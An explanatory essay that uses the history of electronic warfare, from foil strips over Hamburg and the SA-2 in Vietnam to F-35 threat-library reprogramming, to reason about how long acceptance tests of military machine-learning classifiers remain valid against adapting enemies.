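# Electronic warfare as a guide to how long tests of military AI stay valid

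## What an acceptance test shows, and how an enemy can make it out of date

Electronic warfare means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio and radar, and protecting one's own. It is nearly as old as military radio. DRDO's *Electronic Warfare* (1988), a primer from India's defence research organisation, traces the first reported case to the Russo-Japanese War, when Russian naval commanders tried to jam the transmissions of Japanese ships. Since the Second World War, much of the contest has been over radar and the weapons it guides. There is a long record of equipment that worked well when it entered service but became less effective because the other side found a way to counter it.

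That record is relevant to the machine-learning systems that armed forces now buy, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video. Like a radar or a missile, such a system has to pass an acceptance test before a military buys or fields it. The test measures performance against the enemy as it was at the time. How long the result holds, and when someone should repeat the test, depends a good deal on what the enemy does next.

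### Radar, and what an enemy can do about it

A radar finds things by their echoes. Fehlner, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, defines pulse radar, the common type, as radar that alternately radiates and receives energy. It sends out a short burst of radio waves, and an aircraft in the beam reflects a little of the energy back. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay gives the distance. An echo that arrives after 100 microseconds has travelled 30 kilometres out and back, so the aircraft is 15 kilometres away. The aircraft's direction is wherever the antenna was pointing.

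A radar echo is very faint, and most of electronic warfare follows from that. The energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its power. A signal that the target transmits spreads out only once, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter.

An enemy can detect a radar by listening for its pulses. An aircraft with a suitable receiver can usually pick up the radar before the radar picks up the aircraft, because the pulse that reaches the aircraft is far stronger than the echo that returns to the radar. The receiver measures the signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and how often they come, and compares these with a threat library, a stored set of descriptions of enemy signals. *F/A-18 Electronic Warfare Suite COEA* (Kennedy, 1997) describes a receiver for a US Navy fighter that detects the signals of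 threat systems and identifies the type. Listeners can also record signals to help develop countermeasures later, a purpose listed in a naval weapons course text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The enemy can also jam the radar by transmitting noise on its frequency until the noise hides the echo. This takes little power because the noise travels only one way, and the typical jammer in the DRDO primer transmits between 20 and 400 watts. The jammer's advantage shrinks as the aircraft gets closer, because the echo grows faster than the noise, and at some distance the radar can detect the aircraft despite the jamming.

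Deceiving a radar takes more knowledge than jamming it with noise, because the enemy has to know how the radar tracks targets as well as what frequency it uses. The aircraft's equipment copies each radar pulse and sends it back a little stronger than the true echo, delaying each copy longer than the last. A radar that tracks the stronger return follows the copy and places the aircraft farther away than it is. The operator can recognize noise, but a good false echo looks like a target.

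Jamming and deception are both countermeasures: equipment or tactics that make an enemy sensor or weapon work less well. A change to the sensor or weapon that restores its performance is a counter-countermeasure. Drivers and traffic police supply a familiar example. A driver who buys a detector that beeps when it picks up a police radar gun has bought a countermeasure. An officer who leaves the gun switched off until the car is close, so that the beep comes too late for braking, is using a counter-countermeasure. (The current professional vocabulary, as in the Association of Old Crows' *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), is electronic attack for jamming and deception, electronic protection for the defences against them, and electronic support for the listening.)

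According to a DRDO primer, the effectiveness of electronic warfare equipment only shows when the enemy's systems are present, real or simulated. A tester therefore needs a stand-in for the enemy, and the stand-in can be no more up to date than the intelligence behind it. The primer also compares countermeasures and counter-countermeasures to a ladder, and holds that every countermeasure has its answer. A primer can't establish that as a universal law, and the claim is less useful for testing because it leaves out how long each step takes, which matters most to a tester.

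### What 59 successes in 59 trials support

Many acceptance tests include a reliability demonstration, which uses a sample of trials to support a claim such as "at least 95% successes, with 95% confidence". *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Academies study of US defence testing, covers claims about failure rates for single-use devices, average time between failures for equipment that crews can repair, and the probability of completing a mission. *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of getting through an 18-hour mission without a failure.

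The simplest version has trials that either succeed or fail, and no failures. Suppose a missile hits its target with probability R on each shot, and the shots are independent of one another. The chance of n hits in a row is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If R is low, a long unbroken run is improbable. To find the lowest R that remains believable at confidence C, set Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve:

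R = (1 − C)^(1/n)

With 59 hits in 59 shots and C at 0.95, this comes to 0.9505, which supports "at least 95%, with 95% confidence". Fifty-eight hits in 58 shots would fall just short. Twenty-nine hits in 29 shots give 0.902, enough for "at least 90%" at the same confidence. Jose (2023), who writes on quality engineering, rearranges the formula to give the number of trials, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). He also gives a looser standard, in which 22 trials without a failure support 90% reliability with 90% confidence.

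"Confidence" here means that a missile which really hit only 95% of the time would produce 59 straight hits in about one test out of twenty. People misread it as a 95% chance that the missile is good. A missile that hits 99% of the time, comfortably better than the requirement, still has a 45% chance of failing the test by missing at least once in 59 shots. The Safety and Reliability Society's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British manual, describes both risks, bad equipment that passes and good equipment that fails, and notes that only an infinitely long test would remove them. DOT&E prescribe no standard level of risk and leave each programme to justify its own.

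The arithmetic so far covers only chance within the test. Applying the result to the battlefield also requires assuming that future trials will resemble the test trials, with the same sort of targets, in the same sort of conditions, in roughly the same proportions. Neither the arithmetic nor more test trials can confirm that assumption. A run of 299 hits would support "at least 99%", but still only for targets like those on the range.

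A small change by the enemy can break the assumption. Suppose the missile with the 99% hit rate has passed its test, and the enemy then fits a jammer to one aircraft in ten. The missile now hits those aircraft half the time and the rest as often as before. Its overall hit rate falls to 94.1%, below the requirement, although the missile and its test certificate have not changed.

### Wear, changed surroundings and an opponent

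Parts wear out as seals harden and batteries age, and a test of new equipment cannot measure this. According to the National Academies, operational testing assesses the reliability of a system "as it is initially manufactured". Still, wear is the problem that test organisations are best equipped to handle. The US Air Force's test infrastructure was designed for physical weapons systems, according to Federal News Network's report on a later National Academies study. Engineers can age a component artificially, count its hours in service and replace it on a schedule. Replacing it returns the system close to the condition in which it passed.

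Surroundings also change by themselves. When the inputs to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, change over time, this is called drift. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives several causes: landscapes in satellite images change, dirt builds up on a sensor, or a software update slightly shifts the sensor's data. A model whose training data included no freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold. These changes can be hard to detect and can do serious damage, but nobody is deliberately targeting the system's weak points, and some of the changes reverse with the seasons.

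An opponent changes a system's inputs because the system works. This is adversarial drift, meaning drift that an opponent causes on purpose. Unlike the other changes, it increases with the system's success, because the enemy gains more from countering a better weapon and will spend more to do so. If a missile brings down 5 aircraft in every 100 sorties, a jammer that halves its hit rate saves the enemy two or three aircraft. If the missile brings down 60, the same jammer saves 30 for the same price. The enemy also learns more, because each engagement gives him signals to record and survivors to question, and sooner or later he gets hold of the weapon itself. FPRI's *War and Technology* (2007), an essay from an American foreign-policy institute, says that any weapon used in war will end up in enemy hands and be copied, and concludes that technological superiority rarely lasts.

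A higher hit rate gives the opponent a reason to work harder, but it has no direct effect on wear or the weather. A successful weapon does see more use and therefore wears out faster, but the wear depends on the amount of use, whatever the results. A gun barrel, for example, erodes as much from a miss as from a hit.

Reason's *The Paradoxes of War* summarizes the strategist Edward Luttwak's general theory, in which straightforward "linear" reasoning fails in war because an active opponent has a will of his own. *The Logic of War and Peace*, Hood's 2020 review of Luttwak's book *Strategy*, infers that technical advances give an advantage for a short period before opponents counter them, while less remarkable equipment stays modestly useful for longer. If that is right, the most impressive test results go out of date soonest.

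This theory doesn't predict how long the enemy will take to respond, though. Success gives him a motive, but he still has to work out what is hurting him and be able to build and pay for a remedy. Some enemies never manage it, while others have good intelligence and are ready before the first shot. Only the records of particular weapons can show how long a response tends to take.

A countermeasure also differs from wear in that it works against every missile of the same design at once. Wear affects one missile at a time, so a fleet degrades gradually and its failures look like the independent misses that the formula for 59 trials assumes. Hood reports a related warning from Luttwak that forces which economise by standardising their equipment end up with common weaknesses that are easy to exploit. This warning applies especially to copies of a trained model, because they are identical.

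### Why a trained classifier resembles a threat library

Developers train a classifier to tell trucks from tanks by collecting examples that people have labelled, rather than by writing out rules. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, and in most cases the numbers then stay fixed. According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), a chapter on testing for the US Department of the Air Force, most current models do not learn by themselves in the field; developers train and test them before deploying them. A threat library is similar, but analysts build it by writing down the frequencies and pulse patterns of known radars, and the receiver looks for an entry that fits. Both systems recognise what resembles their stored or learned examples, so an enemy can defeat them by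 presenting something that does not.

The resemblance has limits. An analyst can find an error by reading a library entry, but not by reading a single number inside a trained model. A receiver can also report that a signal matches nothing in its library, whereas many classifiers always choose one of their categories. The National Academies warn that AI models cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside their training data. They also describe how researchers made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by altering the sign only slightly. Testers have few established ways to look for such weaknesses in equipment already in service. In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was asking industry to develop some, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

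### Shelf life, adaptation time and repair time

The shelf life of a test result is how long after the test the system can still be expected to meet the requirement it met in the test. Adaptation time runs from a system's first use in combat to an effective enemy countermeasure. Repair time runs from noticing a countermeasure to having a tested fix in the field.

Adaptation time, repair time and shelf life start at different points and are easy to confuse. Suppose a missile passes its acceptance test on 1 January and first sees combat on 1 July. By 1 October the enemy has a jammer that pushes it below its requirement. Its crews identify the problem on 1 November, and a tested fix reaches them on 1 February. Adaptation time was three months, counted from first combat, and repair time was three months, counted from the diagnosis. The test result's shelf life was nine months, but for the first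 six the enemy had not yet faced the missile. A result can look durable simply because the weapon has not yet been used in combat. During October, which counts toward neither adaptation time nor repair time, the missile was failing while its owners still trusted the test. Retesting can shorten such a gap, but choosing when to retest requires estimating the shelf life in advance, largely from how fast enemies have adapted before.

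Repair time is the part that the weapon's owner controls most directly. Morse and Kimball's *Methods of Operations Research* (1951) quotes the US Navy's Admiral King on the war against German submarines. The U-boats changed their tactics and equipment once Allied patrol aircraft carried radar, and the Allies then had to change their radar and tactics. King judged that the side that countered quickly, before its opponent had perfected the new method, had a decided advantage. He had reason to praise the scientists who sped up his navy's reactions, but it is plausible that a countermeasure does most of its damage before the other side finds a fix.

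The fix must pass a test, so the definition of repair time includes one. After an enemy signal changes, air force units can request emergency reprogramming, which changes the mission data or software in their electronic warfare equipment. The National Academies suggest that procedure as one possible template for urgent updates to fielded AI. They add that a model retrained in the field needs regression testing, which checks that the new version still handles what the old one handled.

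## Foil, jamming pods and air-defence radar, 1943 to 1982

In the summer of 1943, RAF Bomber Command was flying at night against a German defence that depended on radar. Ground radars called Würzburg measured the bombers' positions for guns, searchlights and fighter controllers. A controller directed each night fighter, inside its own box of airspace, to within a few kilometres of a bomber. The crew then closed in using the aircraft's own small radar, the Lichtenstein. On the night of 24 July, over Hamburg, the bombers dropped bundles of metallised paper strips, which filled German screens with false echoes that looked like aircraft. The British called the strips Window, and Americans call them chaff.

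### Why the length of a strip matters

National Geographic's *The bombing of Hamburg foreshadowed the horrors of Hiroshima* credits the British scientist Joan Curran with inventing the foil strips. A radio wave that passes a metal strip drives the strip's electrons back and forth along its length, and the moving electrons radiate a wave of their own, which is the echo. In a strip half a wavelength long, a surge of current travels to the far end and back in one cycle of the radio wave. Each push from the wave therefore arrives in step with the surge already under way, and the current builds up, just as a child on a swing goes higher when pushed once per swing.

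The Würzburg and Lichtenstein radars used wavelengths of roughly 50 to 60 centimetres, so foil strips a little under 30 centimetres long would work against both. By the standard result for thin wires, a randomly tumbling strip of this length has an average effective reflecting area of about 0.15 times the wavelength squared, or 0.044 square metres at 54 centimetres. Two thousand strips therefore have a combined reflecting area of about 90 square metres, which is in the range of a four-engined bomber, and a crewman could push that many out by hand.

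The same strip reflects very little at a wavelength of 3.3 metres, which the Germans adopted next, because it is only a twelfth of a wavelength long. The wave changes slowly compared with the time a surge of current needs to cross the strip, so the current does not build up, and the little that flows radiates poorly. The echo is thousands of times weaker than at the matching wavelength. A strip has to be about 1.65 metres long to work against such a radar.

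### A countermeasure that both sides kept in store

Foil is easy to cut, and the British and German air forces had both thought of using it well before Hamburg. Northlincsweb's *103 Squadron RAF*, a squadron history, mentions a similar German system, Düppel, that the Germans had not yet used. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* reports that the RAF had held Window back for more than a year. According to an account reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, Arthur Harris, who commanded the bombers, had urged the use of Window for many months before the Air Ministry accepted the risk that the Germans would drop the same thing on British defences.

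Using the foil once would reveal how it worked, because the strips fell into fields where anyone could pick one up and measure it. British radar had the same weakness as German radar, and each side feared it would lose more than it gained. By July 1943 the British had less to fear, because most German bombers were busy on other fronts and Britain was bringing in radars of much shorter wavelength.

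This makes it hard to estimate from combat records how long a test result stays valid. The German radars kept working well for more than a year after the British knew how to defeat them, and nothing in the German results for that year could have revealed that the British knew. An adaptation time taken from such a record reflects when the British decided to use the countermeasure, which was long after they were able to use it.

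### Bomber losses and the German replies

On the first night, twelve of 791 aircraft (1.5%) failed to return, according to *Operation Gomorrah is launched*, by the editors of HISTORY.com. An earlier raid, in clear skies under a nearly full moon, lost twelve aircraft (5%), many of them to night fighters, according to the Canadian official history, published by the Government of Canada. Losses of around 5% were also common in the first half of 1943.

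The improvement didn't last through the Hamburg raids. Three more raids followed in the next nine days, and the loss rate rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and then 4.1%. German adaptation caused some of the increase and bad weather caused some, since the fourth raid flew into a violent thunderstorm.

The quickest reply to the foil needed no new radar. Single-engined day fighters, which had played no part in the system of boxes, hunted at night over the burning city, where fires and searchlights made the bombers visible to the naked eye. A German bomber pilot, Hajo Herrmann, had already tried this at the beginning of July, so the Luftwaffe only had to expand it. The twin-engined night fighters then left their boxes too. Controllers broadcast a running commentary on where the bombers were heading, and the fighters joined the bomber stream. According to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against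 North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history that looks back briefly at this period, the advantage of these fighters was that they had the endurance to wait for the foil to disperse.

The technical answer was a new airborne radar, the SN-2, which worked at a wavelength of 3.3 metres and so detected little of the short strips. Night-fighter units had it in quantity by early 1944, about six months after Hamburg. The German firm Telefunken had been developing the set before the first strips fell, so six months understates how long it would have taken to start from nothing.

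Losses over the following winter were heavy. On the night of 30 March 1944, 95 of the 795 bombers sent to Nuremberg (12%) failed to return. Not all of these losses were due to the SN-2. The bombers flew a long straight leg under a bright half-moon, and in the cold air they left vapour trails that fighter pilots could follow by eye. But with the SN-2 in service, Window in its original form no longer protected the bombers as it had over Hamburg.

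The British learned the right foil length by luck, when the crew of a Junkers 88 night fighter got lost on 13 July 1944 and landed at Woodbridge, in Suffolk, with an intact SN-2 radar on board. Within weeks Bomber Command was dropping longer strips to match. New strips were trivial to cut, and the months of delay had come from not knowing what length they should be. The British had been better placed against the earlier Lichtenstein radar, because a German crew had defected to Scotland with one in May 1943 and British scientists could test the strips against it before the Hamburg raids.

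By the autumn of 1944 losses were far lower. The Canadian official history records the loss of twelve crews in operations against Essen, 0.65% of those sent, and losses of under 2% in a raid of 992 sorties on Düsseldorf. But by then the Allied armies had overrun the German radar stations in France and Belgium, and the German fighter force was short of fuel and trained pilots. Jamming aircraft and decoy raids also helped the bombers. Longer strips surely contributed, but those percentages don't show how much.

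### The SA-2 missile, counted year by year

The Vietnam War gives a longer series of figures. North Vietnam's main anti-aircraft missile was the Soviet SA-2, which was 10.6 metres long and flew at nearly four times the speed of sound. At each site, a radar that NATO called Fan Song tracked both the aircraft and the missile, a computer calculated where they should meet, and a transmitter steered the missile there by radio. Nalty reports that a crew needed about 75 seconds to find a target, lock on and launch, and that the warhead was deadly within 45 to 60 metres. Nalty adds that the missile could not hit anything within 9 kilometres of the launcher and that Fan Song could not follow a fast aircraft below about 900 metres.

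On 24 July 1965 an SA-2 missile destroyed a US Air Force F-4 west of Hanoi and damaged the three others in its flight. An SA-2 had shot down Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union five years earlier, and the Americans had watched the North Vietnamese build the missile sites that spring. Dickson judged in *Electronic Warfare in Vietnam*, a study for the US Air War College, that the United States nevertheless provided neither adequate electronic protection for its aircraft nor adequate training in its use.

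The yearly figures for 1965 to 1967 come from the Pentagon's quarterly counts, reprinted in Thayer's *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War* (1975). Those for later years come from Werrell's *Archie to SAM*, a US Air Force history of ground-based air defence. Linebacker I and II were the American bombing campaigns of 1972. The United States had largely stopped bombing North Vietnam for more than three years before they began.

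| Period | Missiles fired | US aircraft lost to them | Losses per 100 missiles | Losses per 100 engagements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 1965 | 181 | 11 | 6.1 | 12.2 | Thayer |
| 1966 | 1,057 | 31 | 2.9 | 5.0 | Thayer |
| 1967 | 3,825 | 62 | 1.6 | 4.2 | Thayer |
| 1968 | about 107 for each aircraft lost | not given | 0.9 | not given | Werrell |
| 1972, Linebacker I | 2,750 | 46 | 1.7 | not given | Werrell |
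| December 1972, Linebacker II | 1,285 | 18 | 1.4 | not given | Werrell |

The SA-2's effect per missile fell by almost three quarters between 1965 and 1967. But aircraft losses per engagement (one occasion on which a site opened fire) barely changed from 1966 to 1967, because crews made up for lower accuracy by firing 2.6 missiles each time instead of 1.7. Thayer's analysts noticed this at the time and thought the North Vietnamese were quite willing to continue. Whether the SA-2 still met its requirement in 1967 therefore depends on whether the requirement was set per missile or per engagement.

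The missile counts are uncertain. The American figures for 1965 to 1967 and 1972 add up to more than 9,000 missiles, but Wikipedia's *List of US aircraft losses to missiles during the Vietnam War* gives only 5,800 launches for the whole war. Several aircrews may have reported the same missile. If so, the true rates were higher throughout, and some of the apparent decline could come from more crews being in the air to report each launch. The losses are also disputed. North Vietnam claimed that the missile shot down 1,046 aircraft, while the same article lists 205 that the United States confirmed as lost to missiles of all types. Werrell's figures for losses during Linebacker I are slightly inconsistent too. He attributes 46 to the SA-2, but elsewhere says that guns, fighters and missiles took about equal shares of 111, which would be 37 each. The fall from about 6 to under 2 is large enough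 that most of these problems would not overturn it, but the smaller movements after 1967 may not be real.

A deeper problem with measuring losses per missile is that it leaves out aircraft shot down by guns after the SA-2 had driven them to low altitude. Three days after the first loss to an SA-2, 46 American fighter-bombers attacked two missile sites from 15 to 30 metres above the ground. Five or six were lost (histories differ), none of them to a missile. According to Nalty, light and medium guns accounted for 90% of the aircraft lost over the North in 1965. Air Power Australia's *SAM Effectiveness* asks how many of those sorties would have come within range of the guns if there had been no missiles, which nobody can say.

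### Evasive flying, radar hunters and jamming pods

Pilots could start evading the SA-2 missile almost at once. Werrell explains that Soviet designers had built it to hit high-flying bombers on a steady course, but for most of the war it faced fighters. A pilot who saw the smoke trail in time dived toward the missile, waited for it to turn after him, then pulled up too sharply for it to follow. This took nerve and clear air, so standing orders told pilots not to fly just above cloud. Warning receivers in the cockpit also helped. They could detect when Fan Song radar operators doubled their pulse rate, 30 to 40 seconds before a launch, and could pick up the steering signal, which began within four seconds after it.

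Timing is the best evidence for how much these measures mattered. In the first quarter of 1966 the North Vietnamese shot down seven aircraft with 43 missiles. In the next two quarters they used 601 missiles to shoot down twelve. The Air Force's jamming pods had not yet reached the fighters, so something else made the missiles less effective. Evasive flying is the most likely cause, and the radar hunters are the other candidate.

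The hunters were two-seat fighters, code-named Wild Weasel, whose second crewman used receivers to find the Fan Song radar. They began flying against the missile sites in late 1965. From the spring of 1966 American aircraft also carried Shrike, a missile that homed on radar signals. Accounts of its success differ. Werrell reports a kill rate of 28% in 1966, falling to 18% in early 1967, while according to Nalty, intelligence analysts could confirm only one hit by the first 107 Shrikes. It helps explain the gap that a launching crew often saw only that the radar had stopped transmitting, which could mean it had been destroyed or its operator had switched it off. In either case, the radar could not guide a missile while it was off. In the last 90 days of the first bombing campaign, 45 Shrikes damaged only three radar vans, but Nalty still credits them with disrupting radar coverage. Much of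 what the hunters achieved therefore lasted only while they were overhead.

The US Air Force was testing a family of jamming pods in 1963. When reconnaissance aircraft took one type to Vietnam in the spring of 1965, high-speed flight broke its internal parts and the pod twisted the aircraft's wing tips. A sturdier version was tried in combat from 26 September to 8 October 1966, on 19 missions of four aircraft each. Every pod transmitted noise on the Fan Song radar's frequencies. The aircraft flew some hundreds of metres apart, so the noise reached the radar from a broad patch of sky and hid their distance and exact direction. In tight formation they would have made a single strong source of noise to shoot at. Once they came within about 15 to 18 kilometres, their echoes grew stronger than the noise and the radar could detect them again.

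Pods became standard equipment in January 1967, eighteen months after the first loss. In that quarter the loss rate fell from 2.9 to 1.2 aircraft per hundred missiles, and Thayer's analysts thought the pods were probably the reason. Nalty quotes one kill for every 35 missiles before the pods and one for every 60 after, which fits the Pentagon's yearly totals. Werrell writes that in the first nine months of 1967 the Air Force lost five aircraft from its pod-equipped forces in the heavily defended area around Hanoi and Haiphong, while the Navy, which had not adopted the pods, lost about 20. The two services differed in their aircraft, routes and targets, however, so the four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to the pods' effect. Nalty found a similar ratio between the Air Force's losses before and after the pods, but called it far from conclusive.

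### What the missile crews changed

North Vietnamese crews responded to each of these measures, mostly without new equipment. Before the pods arrived, the Americans relied on EB-66s, which were converted bombers, to jam the radars from a distance. The North Vietnamese moved missile sites toward the EB-66s' orbits and sent fighters after the aircraft. By July 1967 the EB-66s had retreated so far that their jamming no longer interfered with the radars around Hanoi.

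Against the Wild Weasels, missile crews kept their Fan Song radars warmed up but silent, took the target's position from another radar, and began transmitting only when the aircraft was in range. They also used the faster pulse rate from the start, so American pilots no longer detected the doubling that had warned them of a launch. Some crews switched the radar on to draw a Shrike missile, then off before it landed. HistoryNet reports that they also used dummy sites. From late 1967, or 1968 according to Nalty, crews could also aim through an optical sight, which jammers could not affect but which needed clear weather.

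The pods' noise gave away the aircraft's direction, and operators learned to aim at the centre of it. Because the noise did not reveal the distance, two radars some way apart would each take a quick bearing and the crews would compare them by telephone. This was less accurate than normal tracking, which may help to explain why crews were firing more missiles at a time.

In November 1967 missiles brought down eight aircraft in four days despite the pods. Investigators found two causes. Some Fan Song radars had moved to a slightly lower frequency, outside the band the pods were jamming, and American pilots had been flying closer together to get a tighter pattern of bombs. Instructions went out immediately to spread the formations and retune the pods. The repair was about as quick as such repairs get, because ground crews could already change a pod's frequency with controls on its casing. If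 the frequency had been fixed at the factory, countering the same small change might have taken months.

In December the Americans began jamming the beacon in the missile's tail, which ground crews used to track the missile in flight. By the following April, crews had fired nearly 500 missiles at the Wild Weasel force and shot down three aircraft, two of which had not been using the new jamming.

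### Eleven nights in December 1972

During Linebacker II the SA-2 was finally used against the target it was designed for, the high-flying heavy bomber. On the first night 129 B-52s flew to Hanoi along a single line at a single altitude, according to *Patterns and Predictability*, a study that draws on observers' after-action reports. Three were lost that night, and the total had reached nine by the end of the third night.

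Predictable flying was part of the cause. The bombers all made the same sharp turn after releasing their bombs, which tilted their jamming antennas away from the radars below, and the missile crews fired salvos at that point. The North Vietnamese had also begun guiding SA-2s with a modified gun radar on a different frequency band, which the bombers could neither detect nor jam.

Within days, the Air Force made the fixes it could. It varied the routes, altitudes and timing, installed jammers for the new band, and spread foil in a wide blanket instead of a narrow corridor. The blanket raised the share of bombers with foil cover at bomb release from 15% to 85%. Foil had been rare in this war before that summer, partly because the Navy feared for its ships' radar, much as the Air Ministry had feared for Britain's. A version of Shrike for the new band arrived on 27 December, nine days into the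 campaign.

On Werrell's figures, the US lost nine B-52s over the first three nights, about 3% of sorties, and six over the remaining eight, or 1.4% of some 420 sorties. The fixes explain part of the drop, but the later raids also went to other targets, and North Vietnam had run out of missiles by the end. The fixes were quick because most of the parts were already available. For instance, the jammer that worked against the new band had been meant for use against the radars of enemy fighters.

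The SA-2 could still be useful as a defence even when it shot down a smaller share of aircraft. The US Air Force flew 9,315 sorties over North Vietnam between April and October 1972, and Werrell counts only 2,346 that attacked a target. The others were there largely to protect those attackers. A North Vietnamese official who judged the missile by its effect on the bombing would have had good reason to keep it.

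### The SA-6 in 1973 and 1982

All of these adaptations responded to a weapon that the other side had already faced, but in October 1973 the Israeli air force met a new one. Its aircraft carried American jammers and warning receivers suited to the SA-2, which Egypt had been firing at them a few years earlier. When Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, their armies also had the SA-6, a mobile Soviet missile that no one had yet used in a war. The SA-2's Fan Song radar sent out pulses, whereas the SA-6's radar lit up the aircraft with a continuous beam in another band, and the missile homed on the reflection. Israeli pilots often got no warning of a launch, and their jammers had little effect on the SA-6.

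On 7 October Israeli Phantoms attacked the Syrian missile batteries near the Golan Heights, destroying one battery and losing six aircraft. In under three weeks Israel lost about a hundred aircraft, a large part of its combat force. Many fell to guns and shoulder-fired missiles, and accounts disagree on the SA-6's share. The surprise attack also forced Israeli pilots to support ground troops before they had dealt with the air defences. Even so, from the first day the jammers' record against the SA-2 was of little use as a guide to how they would perform against the new SA-6. In the terms used here, the adaptation time was zero, because the countermeasure was in place before the fighting began.

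The result was very different in Lebanon nearly nine years later. Syria had 19 missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, most of them SA-6s. On 9 June 1982 Israel sent over drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. The Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired, which gave away their positions and frequencies. The Israelis then jammed the radars and struck them with homing missiles, artillery and bombs. By evening they had wrecked most of the batteries, and Israel reported losing no aircraft in the attack.

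The missile was largely the same as in 1973, but a rating based on its results that year would have been badly wrong. In the intervening years, Israel had learned its signals and rehearsed the attack. The Syrians had helped by leaving many batteries in the same places for months, where drones could photograph them. This time Israel also chose the day of the attack, as Egypt and Syria had in 1973.

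## Threat libraries and the reprogramming of the F-35

Israel's warning receivers were out of date when the SA-6 appeared in 1973. In a modern aircraft, much of the information a receiver needs to recognise a radar is in a file that ground crews can replace without touching the hardware. When an enemy changes its radar signals, the repair therefore often takes as long as writing, checking and loading a new file. American studies and test reports describe this work in some detail, especially for the F-35 fighter.

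### How a receiver identifies a radar

*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, compares radar identification to a memory game. The receiver scans the bands that radars use and records the frequency, length, strength and arrival time of each pulse it detects. Pulses from several radars arrive mixed together, so the software sorts them into trains that each seem to come from one transmitter. The gaps between pulses in a train give the pulse interval, and the rise and fall in signal strength as the radar's antenna sweeps past gives the scan. A search radar's beam might hit the aircraft briefly every ten seconds, while a tracking radar's beam returns far more often or stays on it.

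Each entry in the threat library gives a range for each quantity, because radars of one type differ slightly and the receiver's measurements contain errors. If all the measurements fall within the ranges of one entry, the cockpit display identifies the radar, and the aircraft may start a response stored for it, such as a particular kind of jamming. If they don't, the receiver may display the signal as unknown or show nothing, depending on its design, and analysts can study the recording later. Operators once did the comparison by hand, using printed tables. Early receivers recorded a handful of quantities, while modern ones may record hundreds.

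An invented library with two entries shows how little an enemy may have to change.

| | Missile radar (library entry) | Airfield landing radar (library entry) | Signal received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (gigahertz) | 9.0–9.2 | 9.0–9.2 | 9.1 |
| Pulse length (microseconds) | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.2 | 1.0 |
| Pulse interval (microseconds) | 480–520 | 680–720 | 500 |
| Scan | one sweep a second | one sweep a second | one sweep a second |

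The signal matches the missile radar, and the pilot gets a warning. If the enemy lengthens the interval to 600 microseconds, the signal matches neither entry, so the pilot sees no name and the jammer has no stored response. An interval of 700 microseconds is worse for the pilot, because the receiver identifies the missile radar as a landing aid and nothing on the display indicates a mistake. A receiver that passed its acceptance test with 59 correct identifications in 59 trials would get all 59 wrong if the test were repeated at this interval.

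The enemy loses little by making this change. With 700 microseconds between pulses, the radar sends about 1,430 pulses a second instead of 2,000, so it collects 29% less echo energy. Because echoes weaken steeply with distance, this shortens the radar's detection range by only about 8%.

Widening the missile radar's entry to 480–720 microseconds would cover both changes. But every landing radar would then match that entry too, and crews soon stop trusting a warning that goes off near every airfield. Whoever edits the library therefore has to check each change against the neighbouring entries.

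### From an unknown signal to a new file

The threat library is part of a mission data file, which also holds the aircraft's stored responses and sensor settings for a region. The file is separate from the aircraft's main code, the operational flight program. If an enemy signal has a new pulse interval, programmers need to change only the file. But if the signal varies in a way the code can't describe, they have to change the code too, and routine code updates take up to two years to reach squadrons. Some programmers told Vedula and colleagues that they put workarounds in the mission data while they waited. These workarounds can clash with the next version of the code, which means more testing.

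The Air Force's instruction on reprogramming has four steps: detect a change, determine its impact, reprogram, and field the change. In practice, each step involves several organisations. To detect the 600-microsecond signal, a suitable receiver has to be within range while the radar is transmitting that signal. If the enemy saves that setting for wartime, as the British saved their foil strips, no receiver can record it beforehand.

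Software can match a familiar signal, but an unfamiliar one goes to analysts. They decide whether it comes from a new radar or an old one with a new setting, and they may ask for more recordings. Their findings go into a database, which specialists use to model the radar and update the mission data. Different receivers measure different quantities, so each type needs its own version of the update.

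Testing starts with computer simulation and may continue with laboratory equipment and flights. Vedula and colleagues found that fixes often don't fully work in their first operational test and go back for more development. When a fix passes, squadrons get a general notice that new data are available and help to judge whether the fix applies to their aircraft and region. Maintenance crews then load it onto one aircraft at a time.

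Vedula and colleagues asked people who do this work how long each step takes, so the times are estimates rather than measurements. The "best" times are for an emergency change to the mission data for a single radar, and the "worst" are usually for a low-priority change that runs into several delays.

| Step | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | days to months | years |
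| Process it automatically | a few seconds | a few seconds | a few minutes |
| Analyse it | immediate if automatic, otherwise 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Store and share the result | minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Gather intelligence on the radar | days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Change the mission data | within 1 week | 6 months | never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Change the flight program | 6 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 3 years (F-16) |
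| Test the update | 9 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 12 months (F-35), 24 months (F-16) |
| Load it on aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

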